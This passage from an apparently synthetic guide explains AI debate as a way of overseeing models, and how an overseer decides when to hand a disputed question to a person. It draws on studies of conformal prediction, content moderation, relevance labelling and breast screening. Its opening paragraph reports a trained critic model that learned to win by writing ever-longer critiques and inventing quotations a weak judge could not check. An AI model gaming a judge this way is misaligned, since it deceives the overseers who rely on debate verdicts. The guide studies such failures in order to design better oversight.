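The overseer should also limit the length of each message and watch who speaks last. Without a word limit, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. With the weakened judge, it also learned to invent quotations, which nobody could challenge when the critique came last. A rebuttal lets the proposer answer, but then the proposer has the last word. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote each round's arguments at the same time, so neither could see the other's final argument before writing its own.

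### When the judge's opinion stops moving

Irving and colleagues recommend asking judges for their opinion at several points during a debate. If each statement near the end still changes the judge's mind, the debate hasn't worked. A steady opinion is harder to interpret, because the judge may have either checked the decisive claim or stopped following the argument.

Judges can become less careful without losing confidence. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, while the judge gave higher scores to worse solutions. An overseer who watched only the verdicts would have seen the judge become easier to satisfy.

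To tell the two cases apart, the overseer can ask the judge which claim is still in dispute, what evidence bears on it and what would change the verdict. A judge who has followed the debate about primes should say that everything depends on whether 9 is prime. But a model can produce a good summary without having used it, so the overseer should also test the verdict itself:

- Replace the decisive evidence with evidence for the other side. The verdict should change.
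- Swap the order in which the debaters appear, as Khan and colleagues did to reduce bias. The verdict should stay the same.
- Give a fresh judge only the final claim and the evidence for it. If this judge can't decide, the debate hasn't reached something checkable.

A judge who passes these tests and is confident has probably learned enough. A judge who fails them may need a shorter transcript or a narrower claim, since more rounds would add to what it has already lost track of. A judge may also follow every step of an obfuscated argument and still be only about 50% confident in the claim. Another round of the same debate would teach that judge almost nothing.

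## Handing an unsettled question to a person

The overseer can end a debate without acting on its result. When a round cap ends the frozen debate about the year 2100, with the agents at 4, 4 and 3, the overseer can return the majority's answer, pass on the short list "3 or 4", or report that the agents didn't agree. Bringing in more agents only postpones this choice. Agents may be wrong even when they all agree, so the overseer needs one rule for ending the debate and another for deciding whether to act on the result without a person.

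### Turning a debate into an answer or a short list

Conformal Social Choice, the method in *From Debate to Decision*, is a rule for acting. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro for four rounds, counting the independent first answers as a round. In each round, every model stated a probability for each option, and a program averaged the three. Options whose average reaches a threshold form the candidate set. With a threshold of 0.38, the rule works like this:

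| Two highest averages | Candidates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.30 | One | The system acts on it |
| 0.46 and 0.41 | Two | A person chooses, starting from the short list |
| 0.35 and 0.33 | None | A person reviews the whole question |

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses questions with known answers. With 99 such questions and a 5% setting, the program takes the fifth-lowest average probability that the models gave to a right answer as the threshold. If a new question comes from the same source, the probability given to its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 99, so it has a 95% chance of reaching the threshold. This holds even if the models' stated probabilities are poor, but the lists of answers that reach the threshold will then be longer.

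Each subject and round had its own threshold, and most were far below 0.38. After the last round, the threshold at the 5% setting was 0.26 in mathematics, 0.027 in physics and 0.003 in law. Law questions kept an average of 6.9 of their ten options, which gives a reviewer little help. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.10, so only mathematics could produce an empty set in the last round.

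More debate can make the lists longer. As the models become more confident, they assign almost no probability to the right answer on questions they get wrong, so the threshold for listing an option has to drop to include it. At a stricter 1% setting, the average chemistry list grew from 7.1 options before the debate to 8.3 after the last round, but at the 5% setting, physics lists shrank from 2.1 options to 1.3.

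### How many errors the method caught

The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and in 469 of these disputes (23.9%) they ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer. Counting questions on which they agreed from the start, the models reached a wrong consensus 586 times. At the 5% setting, the method flagged 480 of these cases (81.9%) by leaving more than one candidate. It also flagged 31.9% of the correct unanimous answers.

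| Unanimous answers | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a person | 480 | about 1,095 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 106 | about 2,339 | 4% |

A person would review about 3.3 flagged answers for each error among them. Reviewing only flagged answers also helps when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Reviewing 100 flagged answers then gives a net gain of about 17 right answers, while reviewing 100 unflagged ones gives a net loss of about 6.

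The totals combine subjects with very different results. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so a flag was almost no help in telling them apart. In mathematics it caught only 4 of 35 errors. When the researchers let the system act as soon as one candidate remained, it still passed 93.8% of law questions to a person.

Much simpler rules caught about as many errors as conformal prediction. A rule that acted only when the highest average was at least 0.95 needed no calibration and flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers, along with 26.8% of the right ones. In mathematics, it caught 60% of the errors. Conformal prediction adds a short list of answers and a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one, but it isn't clearly better at finding mistakes.

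### What the guarantee covers

The 95% coverage is an average over all questions, including those that go to a person. Suppose half the questions produce lists, which go to a person and always contain the right answer. The other half produce single answers, which are accepted automatically and are right 90% of the time. Coverage is then 95%, but one in ten automatic decisions is wrong.

The guarantee also holds only at a round fixed in advance. An overseer who acts as soon as a round ends with a single candidate gives the system several chances to settle on a wrong one. In the tests, single candidates that appeared before the last round were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject, but that accuracy isn't guaranteed for new questions. The guarantee requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. Even when they did, coverage could fall short in a particular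 test, as it did in physics with a different trio of models, where it was 90.5% to 92.6%.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that people sometimes assume average coverage applies to the case in front of them. A candidate set also doesn't show how credible each option is, and there is no single best way for a person to use one. A reviewer who receives only two options can't tell whether their averages were 0.46 and 0.41 or 0.60 and 0.39. The overseer could pass on the averages too, after checking them on questions with known answers. For example, options averaging about 0.46 should be right about 46% of the time.

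### Disputes over facts, meaning and values

Calibration needs questions with known answers, so it can't settle what to do when people disagree about what a right answer would be. Who should receive a dispute depends on what the agents disagree about:

- Facts: one agent thinks that 2100 has a 29 February, and the other doesn't. Anyone with a reliable calendar can settle this.
- Meaning: both agents know that 2100 has no leap day. One counts the days that pass between 28 February and 3 March and answers 3, while the other counts both end dates and answers 4. The person who asked the question has to say what they meant.
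- Values: two agents agree that one patient has waited longest and that another would benefit most from the only free appointment, but disagree about who should get it. Someone responsible for the clinic's priorities has to decide.

Both calendar disputes have the same votes, 3 against 4. To tell them apart, the overseer can instruct both agents to count only the days that pass. If the split disappears, the agents were disagreeing about what the question meant. If it remains, the overseer can give them the calendar. If they still disagree after both steps, the cause may be a difference in values, but an agent could also have reasoned incorrectly.

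### Sorting disputes by the agents' reasons

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a way to sort disputes automatically. Five copies of one model decide whether to keep or remove an online post, each told to emphasise a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. A program converts their written reasons into embeddings and measures the average similarity between them. It also checks whether enough agents reached the same verdict. These two results together determine a default action.

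| State | Reasons | Verdicts | Default action | Human disagreement, 600 posts | Human disagreement, 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | Decide automatically | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Different | Seek more context or run another round | 0.75 | 0.73 |
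| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Different | Send to a person | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak reason that agents that describe a post differently may lack context, so more information could help. Agents that describe it the same way but reach different verdicts more plausibly weigh values differently, and further discussion might only hide the conflict. A high-risk case or a legal requirement sends the post to a person regardless of whether or how the agents disagree. If the risk is low and review is expensive, the system may act on the most common verdict despite the disagreement.

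The last two columns show how much human annotators disagreed about the posts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for 1,000 posts come from a follow-up, *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026). Annotators disagreed more about posts that divided the agents, but the scores for the two states of agent disagreement differed by only 0.03 in one test and 0.08 in the other. Annotators also disagreed substantially about the posts in convergent agreement, which the system would decide automatically, though the tests had only 24 and 41 such posts.

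The system flagged 84.5% of the posts that people disagreed about most, and 40.1% of the posts it flagged were in that group. These rates imply that it flagged roughly 420 of the 600 posts, although only 76 were in convergent disagreement. The test therefore mostly measured whether any disagreement among agents predicts disagreement among people. It didn't show that the system can tell which disputes need context and which need a person.

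In the follow-up, sorting by both reasons and verdicts scored 0.59 on F1, which combines the two rates. A rule that used only the difference between reasons scored 0.51. The advantage held with two other models but disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions, so the method depends on designers choosing relevant perspectives.

One post in the follow-up complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". The agents emphasising harm and community norms wanted to remove it, and those emphasising free expression and the law wanted to keep it. They may have disagreed because they weighed safety and free expression differently, or because nobody had told them who "these people" were. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these explanations. Neither test measured whether extra context resolved any disputes or whether people made better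 decisions on the posts they received.

### How much work escalation creates

Ban and colleagues built a system in which two agents debate whether passages answer search queries. After one round, the agents still disagreed on 12,182 of 116,622 passages. A second round settled two-thirds of those disputes. The remaining 4,056 passages, 3.5% of the total, went to three paid annotators each, and the human work cost about $506. Using a single model's confidence to choose which passages to send to people was much less efficient. At the same escalation rate, that method's balanced accuracy on the passages it labelled itself was 82.1%, about 13 points below the debating pair's. Even when people handled a quarter of the passages, its accuracy was only 87.8%.

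Sending only disagreements to a person can leave most errors uncorrected. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, suggests sending split votes to experts. Its mid-tier models split their votes on about 25% of questions. Split votes were right 48% of the time and unanimous votes about 70%. At those rates, 100 questions would produce about 13 errors in split votes and 22 or 23 in unanimous ones. Even experts who never made a mistake would correct just over a third of the errors if they reviewed only the split votes.

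*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports on a system in which people made the screening decision for records the agents disagreed on. Screening was more accurate than when people worked with a single-agent system, but it took somewhat more review time.

Breast screening provides larger-scale evidence, though the AI reads images and doesn't debate. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with a Google model on past scans from 45,602 women at two centres. This halved the initial human readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated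 only disagreements.

Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Another study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found 60.3% more arbitration readings and 32.1% less reading time overall. Some services let radiographers do the initial readings but not arbitration, so the specialists who settle disputes can end up with more work even though the service as a whole saves time.

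### How well people decide the cases they receive

Arbitration in the study by Warren and colleagues removed most false alarms. The human reader or the AI had flagged 11.8% of women without cancer, and arbitration reduced the share due for recall to 3.2%. But the arbitrators also overruled the AI in 93 cases that it had correctly flagged for recall. In 80 of these, doctors found the cancer only later, between screenings or at the next one.

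In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers could check the location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. Arbitrators can overrule an AI that is right, just as a majority can overrule a correct minority in a debate. Even so, the AI with arbitration was no worse overall than two human readers with arbitration, within the study's five-point margin.

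Telling people that an AI has declined to answer can also change their decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients whose breathing problems could have up to three causes. The AI hid assessments that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that it "defers to you", but still showed its other assessments. The table covers only conditions for which the AI's assessment was likely to mislead.

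| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| The misleading assessment | 50% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% |

Deferring avoided some of the harm of a wrong assessment, but clinicians missed more treatments than they did with no AI. The difference in accuracy between deferral and no AI could be due to chance, while the increase in missed treatments was statistically clear. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI assessment as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the causes the AI still displayed. A short list of options could mislead a reviewer in the same way. The overseer should therefore say that the right answer may be missing and let the reviewer choose an option that isn't listed.

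The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should also see the AI's answers or arguments. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, people judged deferred cases better when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its answer. In the study by Ban and colleagues, seeing the agents' final arguments raised reviewers' balanced accuracy on disputed passages from 87.3% to 92.0%, and reviewers agreed with one another more often. The results may differ because a single answer anchors reviewers, while opposing arguments direct their attention to the evidence. An overseer could ask for the reviewer's own answer first and then show both sides, though neither study tested that order.

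Ban and colleagues also compared people with a model that settled the disputed passages after reading the debate. Balanced accuracy over all 700 test passages was 95.1% with people and 93.3% with the model. The comparison is rough because only about 25 of those passages were in dispute.

For disputes over values, the choice of reviewer can determine the result. Koshy and Choi (2024), in *Venire*, point out that moderators of online communities often disagree, but one person usually decides each case because resources are limited. Their tool uses machine learning to help choose which cases go to a panel, and moderators who tried it felt more confident about difficult decisions. The study doesn't establish that those decisions were better, but a panel can reveal disagreement that a single reviewer's decision would hide. If the panel splits as the agents did, the question should go to whoever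 is responsible for the policy, along with the arguments from both sides.
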